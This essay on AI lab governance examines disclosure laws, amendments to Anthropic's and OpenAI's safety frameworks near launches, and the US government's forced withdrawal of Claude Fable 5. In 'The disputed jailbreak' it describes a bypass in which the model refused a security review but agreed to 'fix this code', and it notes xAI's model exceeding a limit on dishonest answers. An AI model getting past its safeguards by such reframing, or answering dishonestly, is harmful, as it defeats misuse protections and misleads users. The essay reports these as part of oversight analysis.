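Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to report on a model's risks to the EU's AI Office, rather than to the public, by the time they place the model on the European market. They may send the full report up to 15 business days later if they act in good faith and supply an interim report without delay. They must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A missing public model card is therefore weak evidence that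 a lab has breached the code, because the lab could satisfy the AI Office for months without publishing anything.

California has yet to enforce this duty in a case about timing. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent practices in developing and testing dangerous models (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53, so more duties of this kind are coming.

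### Lags since 2025

The later rows of the table look much better than the earlier ones. Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all had a card or safety overview on launch day. It is unclear whether the first version of Gemini 4 Argon's card came out with the model, because Google DeepMind's list gives only the date of the latest update. The mapper would need a copy of the list from early October to find out.

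This is encouraging but weak evidence of a trend. The table includes the early 2025 cases because journalists noticed that the cards were late, and the later cases because their dates are easy to establish. Some cards were also on time in April 2025, such as the one for o3 and o4-mini. A fair comparison would include every launch by the same labs in both years.

SB 53 can't fully explain any improvement either. xAI and Google published the cards for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, six weeks before the law took effect, though they may have been preparing for it since the governor signed it in September. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August, and the spring's criticism may also have had an effect.

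In 2026 the dispute moved from the date of the card to its contents. OpenAI committed in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and the Midas Project, the watchdog that had accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, alleged that the company had broken the law at least three times.

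OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published results for these models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project notes that this framework has no assessment of loss of control, so those results can't supply one.

In an alignment, the missing tiers count as a single model move. If "assign risk tiers" is added to the claimed process to make six steps, and the record has the other five in order, the fitness is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. Deep research scored lower, though its card broke no law. The missing tiers contradict the link "OpenAI publishes a risk tier for every new model". It is untested whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately and whether anyone saw them before approving the launches.

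## Safety frameworks amended shortly before a launch

A lab whose planned launch would break its own safety framework can hold the model back, launch it anyway, or change the rule first. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded the company's limit for dishonest answers. Changing the rule is harder to spot, because the lab then complies with its framework on launch day and the only trace is a new version number from a few days or weeks earlier.

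This test concerns whether a lab's safety framework constrains the people who decide on launches. There are three possible maps, which differ on what happens when a planned launch would break a rule. On the fixed map, the launch changes and the rule stays. On the adjustable map, the deciders follow the rules but can rewrite one that gets in the way. On the ignored map, they launch regardless of the rules and seldom amend them. A rule loosened just before a launch that would have broken it contradicts the fixed map. It also counts somewhat against the ignored map, since people who can ignore a rule don't need to amend it.

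### Who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This procedure was in place in May 2025 and remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July. Anthropic must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and log the differences.

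OpenAI has a separate procedure for changing each of its two frameworks. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then follows the same route as a launch decision. Seven officers or bodies may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process, but OpenAI doesn't name anyone who approves the updates.

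| Document | Who proposes | Who advises or oversees | Who decides | When outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board | By the effective date |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse | CEO or a person the CEO designates | No deadline |
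| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Any of seven, including the Safety Advisory Group and the general counsel | Safety and Security Committee and the directors of OpenAI Ireland, for material changes | Not stated | Within 30 days after a material update |

At OpenAI, the person who decides whether a model launches also decides whether to change the main rules about launching. Only the board can overrule him, and it would have to do so afterward. At Anthropic, the two people who approve launches need the board's agreement before they can change a rule. On paper, Anthropic's framework is therefore harder for its deciders to change, although the two companies would look the same if Anthropic's board always agreed.

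Under the 30-day allowance, OpenAI could amend its second framework, launch a model under the new text and publish the change four weeks later. A mapper should therefore wait a month before recording "no amendment" beside a launch.

Version 3.4 also corrects two links on the map of Anthropic. The map lists joint approval of launches by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer as implicit since February 2026, but version 3.4 explicitly gives the two "the ultimate determination" on the risk assessment and any deployment plans that follow from it. The map's claim that "the Trust cannot stop a launch directly" is also too strong. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. In that one situation, the Trust can withhold an approval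 Anthropic needs. Anthropic lists no change to this rule in the log for versions 3.1 to 3.4, so the rule probably dates from February.

### Looser, tighter or clearer

The table sorts the main changes by their effect on the lab, based mostly on the two companies' own change logs. An amendment's date, which critics tend to notice, does not show whether the rule became easier to satisfy, and neither does the fact that companies tend to describe the amendment as a refinement.

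| Version | Looser | Tighter | Clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; the board no longer approves evaluations in advance | Staff must argue that a model is well short of a threshold; new threshold for AI research | "ASL" now refers to safeguards, not models |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Splits the AI research threshold in two |
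| OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Persuasion is no longer covered; less emphasis on safety drills; clause on rivals' releases | Separate reports on safeguards | Five criteria for which risks to track |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer kinds of insider | None | None |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Drops the unconditional pledge to pause | Risk Reports and public safety roadmaps | None |
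| Anthropic 3.1, 2 April 2026 | None | None | Meaning of "double the rate of progress"; freedom to pause |
| Anthropic 3.2, 29 April 2026 | None | New powers for the Trust | None |
| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Direction unclear: threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | | Terminology |
| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Fewer staff see the full Risk Report; narrower threshold for automated research | Must disclose redactions | Several reviewers may share one report |

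Some entries are debatable. Anthropic appears to have adopted the six-month interval in version 2.0 to fit the late evaluations of 2024, though it argued that the earlier, shorter interval led to rushed tests. Both accounts can be true, but the rule is looser either way because the company may now go longer without a full evaluation.

Version 3.2 is a useful control because it gave an outside body more power and somewhat limited Anthropic's own freedom. An outsider who thinks every amendment serves the next launch has to explain why the company made this one.

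### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3 protections. Eight days earlier, it had amended a footnote that defined which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

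Anthropic argued in the change log that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument would have been just as plausible in October 2024, so it doesn't explain the timing of the amendment. An outsider needs to know whether Anthropic's controls on 22 May would have met the old footnote. If so, the amendment made no difference to the launch. The Safeguards Report that the two approvers read should contain the answer.

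The critics at the time focused on a different rule. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published by the newsletter Obsolete on launch day, cited a promise in the company's first policy, from September 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The version in force on 22 May 2025 contained no full definition. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, and that these were still missing.

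Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if Anthropic could take it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson rejected the idea that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, and cited the procedure in which the board approves changes and consults the Trust. Obsolete replied that Anthropic had designed the procedure itself and should flag more clearly any change important enough to need the Trust's involvement. It also noted that the Trust was due to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

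Both sides were partly right about whether Anthropic had disclosed the change. Obsolete had to amend its article to say that the change appeared in a redline on Anthropic's site, though the main version history didn't mention it. A reader pointed out that it was also in the change log at the end of version 2.1, where Anthropic wrote that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic had replaced the promise with one to reconsider the whole list of thresholds after each upgrade.

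The change log dates the removal to 31 March 2025, 52 days before the launch and so outside any two-week window. It may still be the more revealing of the two amendments, because Anthropic dropped the promise when it already expected that its next top model might need ASL-3. If the promise had stayed, the company would have had to finish the ASL-4 evaluations first, break its word, or argue that provisionally activating ASL-3 didn't count as reaching it.

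### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, a day after GPT-4.1 and a day before o3 and o4-mini. One clause covers the case in which another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only after it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release. It must also meet three conditions:

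- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the clause as "responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". The argument for it is that strict safeguards at one lab do less good once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. The argument against it is that a lab that waits for its least careful competitor to act can always find a reason to relax its own safeguards. The third condition is meant to prevent that, though it still allows labs to lower their safeguards one after another, each a step behind the last.

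The clause doesn't specify who confirms the rival's release or approves the change, so leadership decides after receiving the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Anthropic's comparable provision requires the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies on rivals' conduct.

The provision for relaxing safeguards had no bearing on o3. OpenAI wrote in the same framework that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Models below the High threshold didn't need High safeguards, so there were none to relax. The removal of persuasion from the framework is more likely to have affected o3. From 15 April, no persuasion result could hold back a launch under the framework. Because o3 no longer needed a persuasion rating, outsiders can't check whether the old rules would have held it back.

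OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, so a mapper can describe what its use would look like. A launch at High or Critical with weaker safeguards than before, and no announcement, would contradict the link "OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for rivals only in public". But this test could miss some of rivals' influence, because the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgment. Rivals' releases could therefore influence a launch through an ordinary recommendation, without public acknowledgement.

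### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's largest change to its safety framework did not come shortly before a launch. Under the original policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge.

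Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

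- Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until it matches their standard.

Both depend on what Anthropic believes about other companies, which outsiders can rarely check. If the evidence about competitors is mixed, neither applies. The pretraining delay of November 2026 shows that the deciders can restrain themselves, but it isn't evidence that a framework restrains them, because Anthropic cited no rule for it.

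The timing is still some evidence for the adjustable map. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, already released, was below the threshold. Under the old policy, failing to rule out a threshold had the same effect as crossing it, so Anthropic rewrote the rule as its models were getting close to triggering it. The collective action argument was available at any time, but a company may only take such an argument seriously when the rule is about to constrain it.

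### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5

Version 3.3, which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, took effect on 26 May 2026, 14 days before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic reported in its system card for Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Claude Mythos 5, that the threshold wasn't crossed. It later withdrew Fable 5 on orders from outside the company.

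The company says the revision makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern", which leaves unclear whether it raised or lowered the threshold. The log for version 3.4 records no further change to this threshold. Under that version's wording, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. With its help, a well-funded team would have to be able to design and deploy a weapon that has consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19 and would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

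An older threshold, in version 2.1, covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes. The current wording sets a higher bar, because replacing an expert is harder than helping one, but it also covers private teams with millions of dollars. The difference between helping and replacing matters for the June card, in which Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but still placed it below the threshold. That finding would come close to crossing a threshold based on uplift, but not necessarily one based on substitution.

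Comparing the June results with the wording of version 3.2, which applied until 25 May, would show whether the amendment changed the verdict. It did if the criterion in version 3.2 was significant help, but not if it was already the replacement of experts. Anyone can make this comparison because Anthropic publishes a redline of version 3.3, and a mapper should do so before accusing the company of anything.

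Even crossing this threshold might not have delayed Fable 5. For models above it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to share advice with policymakers. It recommends tougher measures, including security against well-resourced thieves, for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt them alone. After version 3.0, Anthropic had less reason to loosen a threshold because crossing one had fewer consequences.

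Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, 16 days before Claude Opus 5 launched, and narrowed the threshold for automated research. The threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant. The threshold determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report and when its promises to delay apply, so a narrower definition postpones both. Anthropic said it wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up their own development.

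### No published amendment before GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a strong reason to amend its framework in August 2026, because it had expected to do so before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it wrote that the update was still to come and that it meant to involve outside organisations, which have no role in the amendment procedure.

The public record shows no new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in the 16 days before the launch. The 1 September post that declared Astra Critical still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, cites the same framework and threshold. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. An internal amendment remains possible, since OpenAI set itself no deadline for publishing one, but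 if it had rewritten its rules to cover Astra, it would probably have said so while defending the release.

The missing amendment does not support the fixed map, because the rule for Critical models requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Wording this loose almost never needs amending. xAI's limit of 50 per cent on dishonest answers left no such room, so its breach was visible. A framework based on numerical limits will show more amendments and breaches than one based on judgments, even if the judgments constrain the deciders less.

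### Testing for coincidence

Labs launch so often that most amendments will fall near a launch. Suppose a lab launches a model every 40 days and a mapper looks for amendments in the 14 days before each launch. Those windows cover 35 per cent of all days. If the lab made four amendments on random dates, the chance of at least one falling in a window would be 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82 per cent.

Amar Ujala counted 12 Anthropic models released in the 322 days to 18 November 2026, or one every 27 days. If the launches were evenly spaced, the windows before them would cover 52 per cent of that period. If they came at random times, some windows would overlap and together they would cover about 41 per cent. Anthropic amended its policy five times that year, so two or three amendments would normally fall in a window by chance, and the probability of at least one doing so is between 93 and 97 per cent.

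Anthropic has amended its safety framework eight times since 2024, at least twice within 14 days before a launch: version 2.2 before Opus 4 and version 3.3 before Fable 5. If these 14-day windows covered an average of 35 per cent of days over the whole period, two or more of eight random dates would fall within them 83 per cent of the time. Only six or more would be surprising, since that would happen by chance 2.5 per cent of the time. Even if the windows covered just 10 per cent of days, two or more of the dates would fall within them about 19 per cent of the time.

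The count also depends on the window. A 14-day window only just includes Fable 5, whose gap is exactly 14 days, and a 16-day window would add version 3.4 and Opus 5. A mapper who picks the window after looking at the dates can largely choose the result. A window of about two weeks would also miss the promise that Anthropic dropped 52 days before Opus 4.

OpenAI amended its framework one day before launching o3, and that timing is harder to put down to chance. By the same newspaper count, the company launched 14 models in 322 days, or one every 23 days. At that pace, a random amendment would fall on a launch day or the day before about 9 per cent of the time, and less often if launches were rarer in 2025. OpenAI probably timed the amendment and the launch together. It may simply have wanted its new models to come out under the new categories.

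Even honest corrections should cluster before launches, because staff find the flaws in a threshold when they have to apply it to a real model. The calculation is therefore not quite right to assume that amendments fall on random dates unless someone is bending the rules. More amendments shortly before launches than chance predicts would show that launches prompt amendments, but not that the deciders wanted an easier test.

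### Which amendments bent to a launch

For each amendment, the mapper needs to know whether it loosened a rule and whether the upcoming launch would have broken the old rule. The dates of amendments and launches are mainly useful for finding which amendments to check.

| Amendment | Launch | Days before | Did a rule loosen? | Would the launch have broken the old rule? | Verdict on the fixed map |
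|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1 | Opus 4 | 52 | Yes | Yes, if a provisional ASL-3 activation counts | Contradicted on that reading |
| OpenAI framework 2 | o3 | 1 | Yes | Not for the clause on rivals; unknown for persuasion | Untested |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Opus 4 | 8 | Yes | Unknown without the Safeguards Report | Untested |
| Anthropic 3.0 | None in particular | None | Yes | No launch to check | Untested |
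| Anthropic 3.3 | Fable 5 | 14 | Unclear | Depends on the wording of version 3.2 | Untested |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Opus 5 | 16 | Partly | Unknown | Untested |

Even when a verdict is "untested", the evidence can shift belief somewhat. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic loosened a security rule eight days before launching the first model that would have to meet it. As a guess, the probability of that change is 0.02 under the fixed map, 0.20 under the adjustable map and 0.05 under the ignored map. If each map starts at one third, belief in the adjustable map rises to 74 per cent, while the ignored map falls to 19 per cent and the fixed map to 7 per cent. If honest corrections cluster before launches, 0.10 is a fairer guess for the fixed map. The adjustable map still leads in that case, with 57 per cent, against 29 for the fixed map and 14 for the ignored map.

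For Anthropic, that result raises the question of whether the board has ever refused or altered an amendment that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed. One documented refusal would be stronger evidence for the fixed map than any number of launches under unchanged rules. The test for OpenAI has to wait until its rewritten framework appears. Anyone who saves the April 2025 text now can then check whether the first model released under the new framework would also have met the old one's requirements.

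## Withdrawals ordered from outside the lab

The map of Anthropic includes only the company's employees, board members and members of its Trust. In June 2026 the US government forced the company to withdraw two models, and no link on the map could explain it. An event like this can show that a map is missing someone with control over the lab, but the mapper first has to work out how much of the event the outsider caused.

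### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards and reportedly raised no objection when Anthropic announced the release (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying The Information).

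Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around those safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the workaround with White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026).

Officials spent much of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report relayed by Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Dario Amodei joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem. The officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down. Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time and disabled both models for every customer that evening.

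The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after what Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, described as a review of national security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the government ordered and what Anthropic chose

| Date | Government's decision | Anthropic's decision |
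|---|---|---|
| 12 June | No foreign national may use either model without a licence | Disable both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff may use Mythos 5 | Restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Lift the controls on both models | Announce Fable 5's return with a new classifier |
| 1 July | None | Reopen Fable 5 worldwide |

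In a letter to Amodei, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any "foreign person" could use the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties (Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The order didn't cover American users, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

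Anthropic had little freedom in that choice, because the ban also covered its foreign employees and officials had spent the afternoon asking for a complete withdrawal. Still, a mapper who records that the government shut Fable 5 down for everyone would overstate what the order required. The reports don't show who at Anthropic decided on the wider shutdown, so the mapper can't learn anything from it about the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board.

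It is harder to tell who decided to change the safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* treats the new classifier as part of an agreement with the government. Anthropic wrote only that it had worked closely with officials and had acted even though it considered the technique low-risk. The mapper should record the safeguards as "changed during negotiations" and leave the decider blank.

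### The disputed jailbreak

Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his letter, and the department declined to comment on it, so the government's account comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. They feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards in ways that threatened national security. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" to cooperate, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

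Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, though it is unclear how they reached that view. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion with the company, which blocks access from China (Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*).

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow. It said the technique was to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

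The best independent evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's paper and whose account appears in thezvi's post *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned its fixes into test scripts in several manual steps. No database would have listed the planted flaws, which may explain why some press reports described the discovery of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

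Moussouris's account favours Anthropic on the technical question of whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Officials may have applied a different standard and treated any bypass of a Mythos-class model as serious, because Anthropic itself had called such models too dangerous for general release. Even thezvi, who denied that there had been a jailbreak, thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked.

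The government's power to halt a model belongs on the authority map whether or not it had a good reason to use it. The dispute over that reason matters for predicting the next case, because if any narrow bypass is enough to trigger an order, almost every launch is at risk, as Anthropic complained.

### Adding the Commerce Department to the map

The order was consistent with all eight links on Anthropic's map, but it contradicted the mapper's unwritten assumption that nobody outside the map could stop a model. A careful map would include that assumption as its last link, so that an event could contradict it.

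A mapper working from documents would have had little warning. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Ten days later the government used export controls instead, in what Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called their first known use on a particular frontier model.

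Two new links follow, with the same labels as before:

9. The Commerce Department can stop foreign nationals from using a model by requiring a licence, which may force Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone (explicit in Lutnick's letter, disputed in law).
10. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government partners test the model and its safeguards before broad release (explicit since 30 June, when Anthropic promised it).

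Testing before release isn't approval, so the tenth link gives the government no authority to order a halt. US officials helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but that didn't prevent the order.

The legal dispute is about the Commerce Department's formal authority. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identify two grounds in the letter: a statute on emerging technologies, and a rule against diverting goods to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. They call both uses novel. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it the power it claims in the letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If a court agreed with the customer, the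 ninth link would be wrong about formal authority, but the department would still have had effective authority on 12 June, because Anthropic obeyed within hours.

Amazon was a source of feedback to a controller rather than a third controller to add. Its chief executive's call set events in motion, but Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass first, and the model stayed on sale until the government acted. Whether Amazon was a regular source is uncertain, because Nolan describes the call as previously scheduled and about something else, while Politico's source said the administration had asked Amazon for its view.

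The ninth link is useful only if it predicts something about other launches. On the obvious rival map, the order was a one-off that came from a quarrel between Anthropic and the government. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to supply a model without its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the quarrel had left officials hostile. If that map is right, another lab could launch an equally capable model whenever it chose, whereas if the government has a standing power over such models, that lab's launch should wait for officials too.

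### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The test came two weeks later, on 26 June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to selected partners only. The government's part is unusually well documented because OpenAI described it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and "at their request" it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

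About 20 partners had access, each approved by the government, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The Decoder, again citing The Information, traced the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Press reports also say that Lutnick called Sam Altman and warned him not to go ahead without the agreement of more agencies.

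On 7 July Axios reported, citing one unnamed source, that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Reuters couldn't verify this (CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, the approval followed more meetings and further tests by the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the models became public on 9 July.

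OpenAI's own account shows that the government helped shape the release, but the claim that the government had to give permission comes from weaker sources. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks can't capture every way of misusing a model. It might therefore have phased the release to some extent without any government request.

Both sides' preferences are on record, which is rare. Altman said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, and OpenAI wrote that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI complied anyway. This is the kind of disagreement Dahl's test requires, although OpenAI gave up only 13 days of general sales.

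Suppose a mapper had written down both maps on 13 June, with a government-limited launch of the next comparable model having a probability of 0.50 if the power is standing and 0.05 if the order was a one-off. Such a launch is ten times as likely under the first map, so seeing one would raise the standing power from even odds to 91 per cent. But a third map also fits, in which labs can refuse such requests and prefer not to, as the voluntary executive order implies. If the launch has a probability of 0.40 under that map and each of the three starts at one third, the standing power ends at 53 per cent, the voluntary map at 42 and the one-off at 5. The launch would therefore be good evidence for the new link over the one-off map, but it barely tests the link against the voluntary one.

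A case in which a lab refused a government request, launched, and then received an order to withdraw would show that orders back up the requests. Without such a case, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic may still lead labs to comply, because it showed them that an order is possible. Weingast and Moran describe a similar effect in their account of Congress, where the threat of sanctions, the "club behind the door," influences agencies without being used.

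After this event, the link should probably also say that the executive branch decides and Commerce holds the legal instrument. White House offices made the request to OpenAI, Commerce reportedly gave the approval, and officials from several agencies had taken part in the decision on Fable.

Later launches must be checked individually, because a staged release looks the same whoever asked for it. The limits on GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity features and the early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for security experts could both reflect each lab's own caution. The mapper should count them as evidence for the new link only if a dated government request is found. A general launch despite a documented objection, with no order afterwards, would count against the link. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, tests the tenth link only if Anthropic judged that it advanced the frontier in a relevant area.

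### When to add a controller

When an event doesn't fit any controller on the map, the mapper may add one only if it also predicts a different event, because the event that suggested the link can't also test it. The new entry should name the actor, how it acts, what would prompt it to act, and the predicted event, which should follow if the link is right and probably wouldn't otherwise.

Suppose a lab withdraws a model and gives no reason. Before the event, the mapper thought there was a 10 per cent chance that someone missing from the map could force a withdrawal, spread evenly over ten candidates such as investors, cloud providers and foreign regulators. If the withdrawal is 50 times as likely when such a controller exists, the chance that one exists rises to 85 per cent. But the event fits all ten candidates equally well, so each has only about an 8.5 per cent chance of being the controller.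 The map is probably incomplete, but the mapper can't tell whom to add. In June 2026, Lutnick's signed letter identified the Commerce Department. Without the letter, the right entry would have been "unknown outside controller".

A map's defender can always explain a failure by adding another actor, as Dahl's believer in a ruling elite did. After three unexplained events in a year, the defender might have added an investor, a chip supplier and a foreign ministry. The map would then fit everything that had happened without having predicted any of it.

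Asking each newcomer for a prediction doesn't fully solve this, because loose predictions often come true by luck. If each of three imaginary controllers makes a prediction with a 30 per cent chance of coming true anyway, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one will appear confirmed. If each prediction has only a 5 per cent chance, that falls to 14 per cent. An example of a loose prediction is that the government will take an interest in the next big launch. A much better one is that the next lab with a comparable cyber model will limit its launch at officials' request, because until June 2026 no American lab was known to have done that.

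The mapper should also keep a visible record that the earlier version of the map missed 12 June, because adding the Commerce Department afterward doesn't make that date a success for the map. If a prediction based on a newly added decision-maker fails, the mapper should remove the link and list the event it was meant to explain as unexplained again. An honestly kept map will usually contain a few unexplained events.

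## Comparing inferences with later insider accounts

Predictions about future launches can take months to test, but a mapper can check the method sooner on past cases that insiders later explained. As before, the mapper makes the predictions first, using only what was public by a chosen cut-off date, and then reads the insiders' accounts.

A verdict of "untested" can't be wrong, so for this comparison the mapper has to choose the more likely answer. The choice is a hit if it matches the insiders' account and a miss if it doesn't. Sworn testimony and a company's own admissions count as insiders' accounts, but anonymous reports and lawyers' claims don't. A link with no better evidence than those gets no score.

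Anyone who applies this method to a famous case knows how it ended, and will tend to remember having expected it. The best protection is to give the old documents to a colleague who hasn't followed the story. Someone who knew the endings reconstructed the bets below, so their score doesn't come from a blind test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

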